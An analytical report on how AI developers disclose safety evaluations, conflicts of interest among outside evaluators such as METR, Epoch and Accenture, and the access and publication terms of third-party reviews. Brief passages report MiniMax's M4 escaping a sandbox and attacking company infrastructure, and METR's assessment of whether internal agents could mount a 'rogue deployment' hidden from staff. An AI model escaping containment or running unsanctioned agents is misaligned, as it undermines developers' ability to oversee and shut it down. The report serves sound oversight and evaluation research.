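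For example, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all ran a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can troubleshoot laboratory work. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic did the reverse.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, which made it look like a modest improvement. Reed and colleagues added published scores from human experts. The model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The virology comparison is biased in the model's favor because the experts took a harder version of the test, but the other five don't have this problem. Most of the missing human scores were in the benchmarks' original papers, so Google could have included them with little effort.

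OpenAI's virology result shows how a test's format can hide progress. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which created the test, later required models to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 report, so OpenAI can't be blamed for not following it, but it could have warned readers that the easier format might no longer distinguish between the two models.

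There were seven criteria that no report met. No report gave a sample question or a full account of elicitation, or said what evidence would have changed the company's conclusion. The lack of sample questions matters most for private tests. For example, Anthropic reported results on 33 questions about biological weapons, but readers couldn't tell whether the questions required planning or only recalling facts.

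Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have feared helping attackers, revealing commercially valuable methods or leaking test questions into training data. STREAM allows redacted samples and confidential checks by an independent body, which would address most of these concerns. The graders' overall impression was that reports had become more detailed over time, but nobody seems to have repeated their comparison on the much longer cards of 2026.

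### What is missing beside a published score

The Evaluation Cards software covers far more results in much less depth. Reuel and colleagues used it to examine 101,843 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The maximum output length was missing from 95.6%, and the temperature, which controls randomness, from 93.9%. None of the entries for tests of AI agents included the evaluation plan or the limits on the agent.

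Developers disclosed fewer of the basic settings than outsiders did. The collection held results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of model and benchmark. For those pairs, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of them on average.

These figures probably overstate how much developers withhold. The software takes its results from testing tools, leaderboards and contributors, so it may have missed settings that a developer stated in a long PDF. The study's figure for benchmark documentation has a similar problem. The median benchmark had 10.7% of the desired information, or three of 28 fields. But only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching entry in the database that supplies most of the descriptions, so the median benchmark had no entry. The results are better evidence of what readers find next to a score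 than of what developers disclosed elsewhere.

Developers were less often the only source of results for safety benchmarks than for others, at 0.8% of cases compared with 15.1% for tests of agents. However, outsiders can run most of these safety benchmarks themselves, unlike the private tests on which companies base many of their judgements about dangerous capabilities.

### Late, thin and missing reports

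A well-written report is of limited use if it comes out after people have started using the model. In late March 2025, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, while claiming that the model "leads common benchmarks by meaningful margins", according to Fortune (2025). Fortune noted that Google had called the release a "preview", but the model was already publicly available. Google published the report, a model card, three weeks later.

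Google was also late with reports on other models. Dataconomy (2025) reported that Google had last published results of dangerous-capability tests in June 2024, for a model it had announced that February. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, had no report yet. Critics said Google had broken its public commitments.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in 2025 and never published a safety report for it. xAI launched Grok 4 in July of that year without a model card and published one in August.

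By 2026, most prominent new models came with some safety results, and critics complained more about their contents. Google published Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* (2026) in May, but Werth's *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns* criticised the company for refusing to say how often the model makes things up, and contrasted this with the safety figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish. Google had said that Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) contained more essential information than earlier cards, but the additions it highlighted covered training data, distribution and intended uses, not how it tested the model.

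The limitations section of Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* model card is only a few sentences long. It mentions hallucinations, occasional slowness and the model's knowledge cutoff, then refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Someone deciding whether to use the new model has to work out which of the older model's limitations still apply.

At the other extreme, Anthropic's card of September 2026 has 200-odd pages. The average length that Campsie and colleagues found is a poor guide to the industry, because their collection leans heavily towards two companies. The accompanying website, Free Systems' *Model Cards*, shows nine models from OpenAI and seven from Anthropic.

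Length is also a poor measure of quality. Google publishes some of its disclosures in separate safety reports, so its cards alone understate how much it discloses. OpenAI's o3 report was far shorter than Anthropic's for Claude 4, yet the best-described test in each met 11 STREAM criteria. Companies can write more without disclosing more. Wan and colleagues found that submissions to the Index had grown partly because companies now explained why they would not answer, instead of leaving a blank.

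Some popular products have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) examined the documents for 14 widely used image and video generators, looking for tests related to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). It found that only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on the subject, and that Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public card. Their makers may still have tested and protected them, but outsiders have no document they can check.

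### Chinese and open-weight developers

The research firm SemiAnalysis counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), 31 of them had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the specific model. Only nine had one at or before launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models, though the companies may have tested them privately.

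The 3.6% is low, but it isn't directly comparable with any known figure for American companies. SemiAnalysis counted all the releases it found, going back to a time when few developers anywhere published such results, while most studies of American companies cover only recent flagship models. A count of every model that Google or OpenAI has released since 2021 would also include many without a safety report.

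The Transparency Index applies the same questions to companies in both countries and finds a smaller gap. Alibaba and DeepSeek averaged 29 points, while the American companies other than IBM averaged 36.5. The American companies xAI and Midjourney scored below both Chinese ones. Wan and colleagues warn that they may have missed some Chinese material, although a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searches. They also say that Chinese companies may coordinate with their government in ways that the indicators don't capture.

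Chinese companies have recently begun to disclose more. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that DeepSeek has published a policy for assessing and reducing the risks of its most advanced models. MiniMax disclosed that its new model M4 had escaped a sandbox and attacked the company's infrastructure during testing and training. It also said that M4 could break published encryption schemes with no publicly known breaks. These admissions are more alarming than those in most Western launch announcements, but they also advertise the model's power, and outsiders need the test details to judge them.

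Many Chinese models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. Outsiders can test such a model without the developer's permission, which partly makes up for a report that discloses little. They still can't see how the model was trained, which tests the developer ran before release or which results it left out. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at 16 notable open releases and found that none included all the training data information that the official definition of open-source AI requires.

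On the Index, the five companies with open-weight flagship models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed models about 35. But IBM and AI21 Labs account for all of that lead. The three best-known open-weight developers, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged about 30. Percy Liang, who co-wrote the Index, also co-founded Together AI, a company that hosts open models. The paper discloses this interest, and there is little sign that it affected the results, since the paper criticizes the leading open-weight developers.

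The safety sections of open-weight model cards often contain only general warnings, for example that the model may produce harmful content. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found that these sections frequently leave out how the developer tested the model, what went wrong and which attacks weakened its safeguards. The amount of safety language depended more on the developer than on the model's popularity.

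Many model cards also omit the fact that the developer trained the model on another model's output. The new model may have learned its refusals from the older one, along with any test questions the older one had memorised. Without this information, a company that builds a product on the new model can't tell where the model's safety behaviour comes from.

### Models used only inside the company

All these scorecards start from models that a company has released. Developers also use highly capable models internally, including to automate AI research. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that these uses face limited outside oversight. It recommends that developers disclose what the models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is responsible for decisions.

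Most developers report test results when they launch a model, so a long delay to the launch also delays those results. In mid-2026 Google's Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind schedule, The Decoder reported, and no model card was due. If Google's staff were already using versions of it, the public had no test results that applied to that use. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is a partial exception to the usual silence about unreleased models. It covers Model 2, which had not been released, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reported.

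Outsiders can't calculate a disclosure rate for internal models because they don't know how many exist. A company that tells the public about an internal model looks worse than a competitor that says nothing.

### How companies explain the gaps

Companies gave several reasons for declining to answer the Index's questions. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Amazon acknowledged that it did not disclose information on 33 indicators, and Google acknowledged the same for 30.

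Google gave more specific reasons than the others for withholding information. It said that details of its training data could help someone poison that data, and that figures on computing power could help competitors or attackers work out how it had built the model. For environmental effects, it cited the lack of a standard way to measure them. It also treated the total cost of development as highly confidential.

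Most of these explanations are about how companies build their models, and they do little to account for the gaps in evaluation reports. Publishing the number of people in a human baseline or the margin of error on a score would reveal almost nothing about a model's design. Companies may have more reason to withhold elicitation methods, which could have commercial value or help an attacker.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all of the questions. But IBM estimated the cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, so it probably gave up less by disclosing than a company with a much larger and more expensive model would.

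Other companies declined to take part. One told the Index team that it was too busy, and another that it did not see itself as an AI developer. A third said that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell to businesses.

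## Who pays for the tests, and what conflicts of interest follow?

When a company publishes too little for outsiders to check its results, someone else can run the tests. But good tests are expensive and the developer controls the model, so an outside evaluator usually needs the developer's money, its permission or both. Some evaluators also depend on donors who have invested in AI companies, and employ people who used to work at such companies.

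Such ties matter because evaluators constantly make judgements, such as how long to keep looking for a dangerous ability or whether a finding is serious. A stake in the outcome doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but it can bias many of these judgements in the same direction without anyone lying.

### The developer as its own examiner

When a developer grades its own model, its interests matter most if the result is close to a threshold. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic judged that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. Its private estimate was just below 2, and METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold. With an estimate that close, even a slight and sincere preference for the convenient answer could decide the verdict, whereas a conflict of interest could hardly have changed it if the estimate had been 1.2 or 3.5.

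The evidence behind a risk rating can have the same conflict of interest as the rating itself. Better questions would have resolved many of METR's (2026) objections to Anthropic's February staff survey, but all 16 respondents would still have worked for the company whose risk rating depended on their answers.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

OpenAI's headline score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra came from the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark OpenAI had paid for. Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, created FrontierMath and announced it in November 2024. The technology investor Nat Friedman had funded a pilot. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders before reaching an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, which it owns, and later paid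 for harder ones.

The contract required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before revealing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before the November announcement but received it only shortly before 20 December, when OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score of about 25%. The best earlier models had scored about 2%. The first four versions of Epoch's paper on the benchmark did not mention OpenAI. The fifth, released at the time of the o3 announcement, thanked the company for its support, but Epoch did not yet explain that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions. It did so in January 2025, after critics had raised the matter publicly.

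Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known either. Epoch had told them to keep their work secret, and not even to email it, so the questions would not leak into training data. It had told some that an AI laboratory was providing funding, but not which one. Some contributors might have refused to take part if they had known a leading developer would receive their problems and solutions.

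Epoch's accounts of the contract differ slightly. In its first public reply, it said the contract had prevented it from disclosing who was paying and what data the funder would receive. It later clarified that it had always been free to tell contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Both accounts can be true if the contract kept only OpenAI's name and the details of its access confidential. Epoch apologised and said it should have negotiated harder and not compromised on openness with the mathematicians.

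OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally. There is no public evidence that it broke the promise. However, a company that can run a benchmark whenever it likes can benefit without training on it, by comparing dozens of experimental versions of a model and developing the ones that score best. OpenAI's rivals did not have this advantage, because Epoch could test their models and publish the results but could not give them the problems without OpenAI's written permission.

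To check OpenAI's results independently, Epoch set aside 50 of the 300 problems, for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. Epoch's early statements implied that this held-out set already existed, but Epoch was still preparing it in January 2025. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said he believed the 25% score was legitimate but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

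Fifty problems are enough to expose a large unfair advantage but not a modest one. Suppose a model scores 25% on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has. If this access gave it no advantage and the two sets are equally hard, it should also score about 25% on the other 50. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.25 × 0.75/50) = 0.067

so a gap of up to about 13 points could easily be chance. The model would have to solve only about six of the 50 held-out problems, instead of the expected 12 or 13, before the result strongly suggested an advantage. OpenAI could also try to solve the held-out questions itself, since it has them.

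In April 2025 Epoch tested the public release of o3, which scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated. Epoch noted that OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold or more computing power, and that the two evaluations used different selections of problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had tested in December. But for four months, the only published score for o3 on this test came from OpenAI, which had made the model and owned the test.

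Epoch has since promised to tell all contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. These rules would have prevented the secrecy, but they allow a developer to pay for a benchmark or have exclusive access to its answers, so readers of a FrontierMath score still need to know which problems the developer has seen.

### Anthropic and Accenture

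In September 2026 Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes assessing the models' alignment and trying to break their safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. The combined figure in the headline of Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) is an expected investment in building capacity, not Accenture's fee for reviewing a model.

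Anthropic will pay for the evaluations directly. It acknowledged that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and no standard for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic thinks the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments, but neither source exists yet. The lack of an alternative is a fair reason to start with direct payment, although Anthropic could have made the arrangement temporary by promising to move its money into a pool once one existed.

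Accenture also makes money from Anthropic's products. In December 2025 the two companies launched a joint business group to help other firms use Claude. Anthropic (2025) announced that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on the model. Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. If Accenture's evaluators found a serious fault in Claude, they would be criticising a product that their colleagues sell to clients and use themselves.

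On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations published an open letter on embedded evaluation. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators have no "other significant commercial business" with the developers they assess. Accenture appears to be far from meeting it. The signatories do not object to a developer paying its evaluator, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to be confident of keeping their funding after an unflattering report. A fixed fee for one report would meet the rule on payment, but an evaluator that hoped for another contract would still have a reason to be lenient.

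Accenture's size could make it less dependent on Anthropic than a small evaluator would be. Even if it received Anthropic's whole billion, this would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But how far Faculty's managers depend on Anthropic may matter more than Accenture's total revenue. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares evaluators that depend on AI companies with Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its books and selling it consulting services. Enron provided less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it was a very important client for the Houston office that did the audit.

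Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) reported that Accenture announced a similar commercial partnership with OpenAI a few days before the one with Anthropic. This makes Accenture less dependent on Anthropic, but it creates another conflict, because Accenture will have almost as much access inside Anthropic as an employee while doing business with OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival. Anthropic needs confidence that its secrets will not reach OpenAI, and the public also has to be able to trust Accenture to criticise a client.

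### METR's access and donors

METR has tried to avoid conflicts of interest by taking no payment from AI companies. It says its money comes mainly from donations, with a small part from a contract with the European AI Office. Its supporters include charitable foundations, wealthy individuals and the UK government's AI Security Institute. But it accepts what it describes as significant free use of the companies' models for evaluations, research and engineering.

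Free access is unavoidable in some tests because only the developer can provide an unreleased model. But METR also uses the free tokens for its other research and engineering, so losing them would cost it money or slow its work. METR discloses that it receives free tokens but doesn't say how much they are worth. The yearly value of the tokens from each company would help readers judge how much METR depends on that company.

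METR depends even more on developers' permission. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* listed companies' willingness to work with METR and give it the necessary access among the factors that would determine how much third-party evaluation it did. A developer that dislikes a review can decline the next one without breaking any contract. The developer may also control what METR can publish. In its October 2026 assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

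METR has tightened its rules on donations. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, once wrote that METR was open to gifts from employees of AI laboratories who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses all donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies. The new rule removes an obvious conflict of interest, but it doesn't cover donors who invest in those companies without working for them.

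Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that these investors are the larger problem. He mapped the ties among AI companies, donors and the 12 member organisations of the AI Evaluator Forum. He found that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that set up and finance evaluators, and that staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has spent heavily on reducing risks from AI. Bak-Coleman asks whether the public would trust an organisation called "Cleaner Futures" to assess oil companies if a charity backed by the companies' investors funded it.

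Some of METR's supporters fit this description. METR has received donations on the recommendation of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main backer is Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, invested in the same round, and he co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which has also donated to METR. These investments don't show what either man owns today. Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some investors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles. A donor who has done this no longer gains personally when the shares rise, but the charity does, and it then has more money to give to evaluators.

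METR's conflict policy offers a way to judge such ties. Staff must record the full details of any possible conflict among the people working on an assessment, and what those people did. They then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read these details would have "materially less trust" in the result. METR says it reduces conflicts where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Bak-Coleman applies the test to METR's funders, but the passage he quotes is about staff. METR could extend the test to funders by publishing, with each assessment, the share of its income that came from people known to have a stake in the company being assessed.

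METR doesn't appear to have answered Bak-Coleman directly, but it says generally that independent funding helps keep its research accurate. Its record is some evidence for this, because it has published findings that Anthropic is unlikely to have wanted, such as that the company's February argument did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low or very low, which is the conclusion that matters most to an investor. Either an honest evaluator or one slightly too lenient on the most important question could easily have reached both findings.

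A donor's interests can also conflict with each other. An investor gains if an evaluator reassures the public, but someone who donates out of fear of AI may welcome alarming results, and an evaluator that finds no danger may struggle to raise funds. Bak-Coleman's map shows who is connected to whom, but not which of these pressures is stronger or whether either has changed a result. His case is strongest on public trust, which an organisation can lose even if it has never changed a result. He says he used AI extensively to build the map and asks readers to report errors.

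### Shares and careers

AI companies often pay employees partly in shares, including the employees who assess whether a model is safe. A researcher with $2 million in shares would lose $100,000 on paper by recommending a delay that cut the company's value by 5%. Critics have argued in public discussions with Anthropic staff that nobody who evaluates a model should stand to lose a large sum if their findings count against releasing it. Companies could pay safety staff entirely in cash, but if this lowered their total pay, some strong researchers might choose to work on making models more capable instead.

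Staff at outside evaluators may also own shares in AI developers, and so gain if those companies succeed. Koivula and Tlaie note that evaluators will recruit some technical staff from AI companies, and that these people usually have to wait before they can sell their shares. Staff may also hope to work for a company they are testing, and a harsh report could hurt their chances.

People often move between developers, evaluators and policy bodies. Page Hedley, who runs the AI standards organisation Guidelight, previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, was a research fellow at Georgetown University and headed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds have supported METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, advised the evaluator Transluce when it was starting and co-founded a company that insures AI risks. In January, Fortune (2026) reported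 that OpenAI's former policy chief, Miles Brundage, had set up a non-profit institute and was calling for independent safety audits.

A career like this can make someone too sympathetic or too hostile to a former employer, but it can also make them much better at the job. In an August article on the FRONTIER Act, a proposed American law, Fortune (2026) noted that most expertise in the safety of advanced AI is inside the companies that build it. Evaluators that refused to hire anyone with such experience would have fewer conflicts but would be easier to mislead. A rule that new staff must sell any shares and wait a year or two before assessing a former employer would preserve most of the benefit of hiring them.

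Public bodies can have conflicts of interest too. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that a UN panel on AI had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which the panel had assessed. The UN acknowledged the conflicts. Governments may use the panel's work because they expect it to be more independent than the companies' reports, so these ties matter even though they don't show that the panel changed its findings.

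### Declaring a conflict or stepping aside

Academic publishing has the most developed rules on declaring conflicts of interest. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires accepted papers to state who funded the work and any competing financial interests. The Nature journals ask about funding, employment, shares and non-financial interests. Many medical journals use a standard form that also covers authors' relevant financial relationships over the previous three years. Such declarations let readers learn, for example, that the main study criticising Chatbot Arena had 13 authors, eight of whom worked for a company with its own models on the site.

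These rules don't cover most of the documents in which developers report their tests. A company publishes its system cards and launch announcements itself, so no editor can insist on a declaration. Financial declarations can also miss what matters most about a benchmark. Epoch's note thanking OpenAI for its support might have satisfied a rule on naming funders, but it didn't tell readers that OpenAI owned the questions and had most of the answers. A useful declaration for an AI evaluation would cover at least four things:

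- who paid for the test, and roughly how much
- who owns the questions and has seen the answers
- what other business the evaluator does with the developer
- which of the people involved hold shares in the developer or recently worked for it.

Declaring a conflict of interest lets readers discount a result, but it does not remove the incentive, and it may or may not make evaluators less biased.

Recusal, in which people with a conflict take no part in an assessment, removes some incentives. It works well when one member of a large team owns shares, but less well in a field with few experts. METR lists about 25 technical staff, so it could not exclude many of them from a major review. Accenture could keep the people who sell Claude out of the evaluation team, which would reduce day-to-day pressure, but the evaluators would still work for a company that profits from the sales. Recusal can't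 help when the whole organisation depends on a developer for money or access.

### Changing who pays and who chooses

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. At 2025 spending levels, that would be about $10 million to $50 million per company. Anthropic's planned $1 billion averages $200 million a year, four times the top of that range, so lack of money is not the main obstacle to such a fund.

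An independent non-profit would run the fund with advice from industry and civil society. It would set minimum qualifications for evaluators, rotate those that had worked with one company for a long time, and provide a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie see Germany's TÜV inspection bodies as an encouraging precedent. After a steam boiler explosion killed one person at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 businessmen founded an association to inspect boilers, which grew into a trusted system for testing cars, medical devices and much else. Tlaie was a fellow at SaferAI, which works on assessing AI risks and could benefit from more funding for such work.

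A pooled fund removes an evaluator's fear of losing a particular client. But the companies that pay into it share interests, such as avoiding tests that would delay all their releases. They could press the fund to choose undemanding methods or jointly threaten to stop paying. The fund would be safer from this pressure if contributions were compulsory and the companies had no control over its board.

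Government funding would make evaluators more independent of developers. The UK institute and the European AI Office already provide some of METR's income. A government can also require developers to give evaluators access, so that it no longer depends on the developers' goodwill. Under the European Union's code of practice, as Fortune described it, developers of the riskiest models are expected to give outside evaluators free access for testing. But governments have their own interests. They may want their country's companies to win, and they buy AI for their armed forces and public services. A new administration can also cut an evaluator's budget.

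A regulator or fund could also assign evaluators, so that developers can't choose a lenient one. Good evidence for this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to hire and pay their own private auditors. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator in which some factories received a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central pool paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors repeated some of their measurements. In the second year, the auditors also earned more for accurate reports. They were about 80% less likely than ordinary auditors to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

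The experiment changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone. But it shows that a client can influence an auditor in many ways. The table compares who chooses and pays the evaluator under each arrangement, and what a developer could do after a damaging report.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | How a developer could retaliate |
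|---|---|---|---|
| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, with Accenture also investing | End the contract or give Accenture less other business |
| METR's reviews | METR and the developer, by agreement | Donors, with free model use from developers | Refuse access or stop the free use |
| Koivula and Tlaie's fund | The fund | Developers jointly | Press the fund to change its methods |
| Government institute | The government | Taxpayers | Lobby ministers, or refuse access where it is voluntary |
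| Assigned evaluators, as in Gujarat | A regulator or fund, at random | A central pool | Challenge the findings or lobby to change the system |

AI evaluation would be harder to organise this way than pollution checks. An inspector can measure a chimney's smoke again and compare the results, but there is no agreed measure of whether a model is safe, and few organisations have the skill to test the most advanced models. With only four or five qualified evaluators, random assignment would soon send the same evaluators back to each developer. A regulator could still assign a second evaluator to repeat a random sample of the first one's tests. The signatories of the September letter ask for something similar, with several evaluators inside each company who are free to tell the public where they disagree.

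## What may outside evaluators see and publish?

An outside evaluator works under an agreement with the developer, and the terms largely determine how useful its findings are. Two equally skilled evaluators could disagree about a model because one had three days with the public version, while the other had three months with a version without safeguards and the company's internal test results. Readers also need to know whether the developer could change the report or block its publication.

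### What the agreement has to settle

Evaluators often need a version of the model without its safeguards as well as the finished product. For alignment tests, it also helps to see the raw chain of thought, the text in which the model reasons before it answers.

Some questions also require internal evidence. An evaluator can't tell from the model alone whether the company's monitoring would catch the model misbehaving, or how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Answering these questions takes logs, staff interviews and records of computing power. Only the developer can provide these, so it can decide which questions outsiders are able to study. The developer also sets the deadline, and an evaluator with little time has to rely on the company's own results, as METR did in its ten business days with Mythos 5.1.

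The agreement should also specify who controls publication. A veto is harmful mainly because it lets the developer hide unfavorable reviews. Suppose a model has a serious fault that any one evaluator would miss 30% of the time. If the developer commissions one review and has to publish it, the model has a 30% chance of a clean report. If the developer commissions three independent reviews and can block any of them, it has a 66% chance (1 − 0.7³) of getting at least one clean report to publish. Readers could allow for this only if they knew how many reviews the developer had commissioned.

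A company's right to redact is harder for an evaluator to refuse, because few companies would otherwise show an outsider their secrets. If the company has that right, the evaluator needs the right to publish a redaction statement. After METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, Sato, a METR staff member, listed what the published report left out: details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report that METR had given OpenAI. He added that none of this affected METR's conclusions. Readers had to trust METR's judgement on this, but they knew what kind of material was missing.

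### AEF-1 and SecureBio's rules

The AI Evaluator Forum, which published the September 2026 letter on embedded evaluators, also has a general standard for outside assessments, AEF-1. SecureBio, which created the virology test that several developers use, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it complies. The account groups the requirements under five headings: sufficient access and resources, few conflicts of interest, control over the analysis, transparent methods and results, and protection of sensitive information.

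SecureBio asks developers for a version of the model as close as possible to the one customers will get, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for a version without safety filters or safety training. A developer may refuse, so SecureBio discloses which versions it received and how long it had access to them. If it thinks the access was too limited to assess some ability or safeguard, it says so in its public report.

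SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the writing of its public reports. Developers see each report before publication and can point out confidential business information, which SecureBio then redacts. It also withholds details that could help someone make a biological weapon. Developers have no authority to redact results "to conceal performance or unfavorable findings", and SecureBio states whether any redaction materially affects its conclusions.

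That rule depends on the purpose of a redaction, which can be hard to judge. A bad score is not a trade secret, but a company could plausibly claim that the settings behind it are confidential, and readers might be unable to interpret the score without them. The statement about material effects therefore matters more than the ban, because an evaluator can make that statement without proving what the company intended.

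SecureBio has added several rules to AEF-1. It keeps a held-out set of tasks and regularly checks whether models score differently on the rest. Its tests include canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that make leaked copies easier to find. When it runs private tests for developers, it doesn't give them the solutions, and it reports only overall statistics so that they can't identify particular tasks and train for them. OpenAI had much more control over FrontierMath than developers have over SecureBio's tests.

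SecureBio also publishes its own report or statement alongside the developer's, as it did for GPT-5.5, so that the developer can't present a finding out of context. It does so only when it considers public disclosure appropriate, so the absence of a report doesn't show that SecureBio found nothing wrong.

AEF-1 sets minimum conditions, but it doesn't grade how thorough an assessment was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for this. At the lowest, auditors examine a company's systems for a limited time. At the highest, they verify its claims continuously, with methods meant to work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the next one up as a near-term goal for the most advanced. With such a scale, readers could tell whether a company that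 calls itself "audited" had a two-week review or permanent supervision.

### Reviews that Anthropic could block

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much the terms can vary, even between the same two organisations. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage, METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts. Seeing both lets a reviewer judge whether the public version is misleading.

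METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published in May 2026, had a narrower scope. Its main finding was that the argument in Anthropic's section on automated research was weak. That section relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests and the staff survey. The review tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions, but it does not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of the report.

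Anthropic had the most control over the review of its August misalignment argument, which METR published on 20 October 2026. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto all of it. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic redacted nothing, and that its comments on their draft led them to make minor changes but not to change any conclusions. They had agreed to do the work before Anthropic announced wider access for evaluators, and expected different terms in future.

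An unused veto can still influence a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write. They may leave out a criticism they expect to cause trouble, and a redaction statement would not reveal the omission. There is no sign that this happened here, but "no redactions" is weaker evidence of independence when the company could have blocked publication.

### The Frontier Risk Report

In early 2026 METR tried a different arrangement with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot assessed the risks from AI agents inside the four companies between 16 February and 16 March. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, which advised on the agreements, says the resulting *Frontier Risk Report* is more than 300 pages long.

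Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought. The companies also provided non-public information about the models' abilities, how staff used and monitored them, and the pace of progress. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies then decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report.

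METR examined whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It looked for evidence of means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would stop them). It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust against a company's efforts to find and shut it down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that regular assessments of a whole company are much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of a single model at its release.

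The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft as a courtesy a week before publication. After they commented, METR made small edits for accuracy and added some information. METR called this a meaningful improvement on earlier arrangements, which required it to submit certain reports for approval, but acknowledged that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

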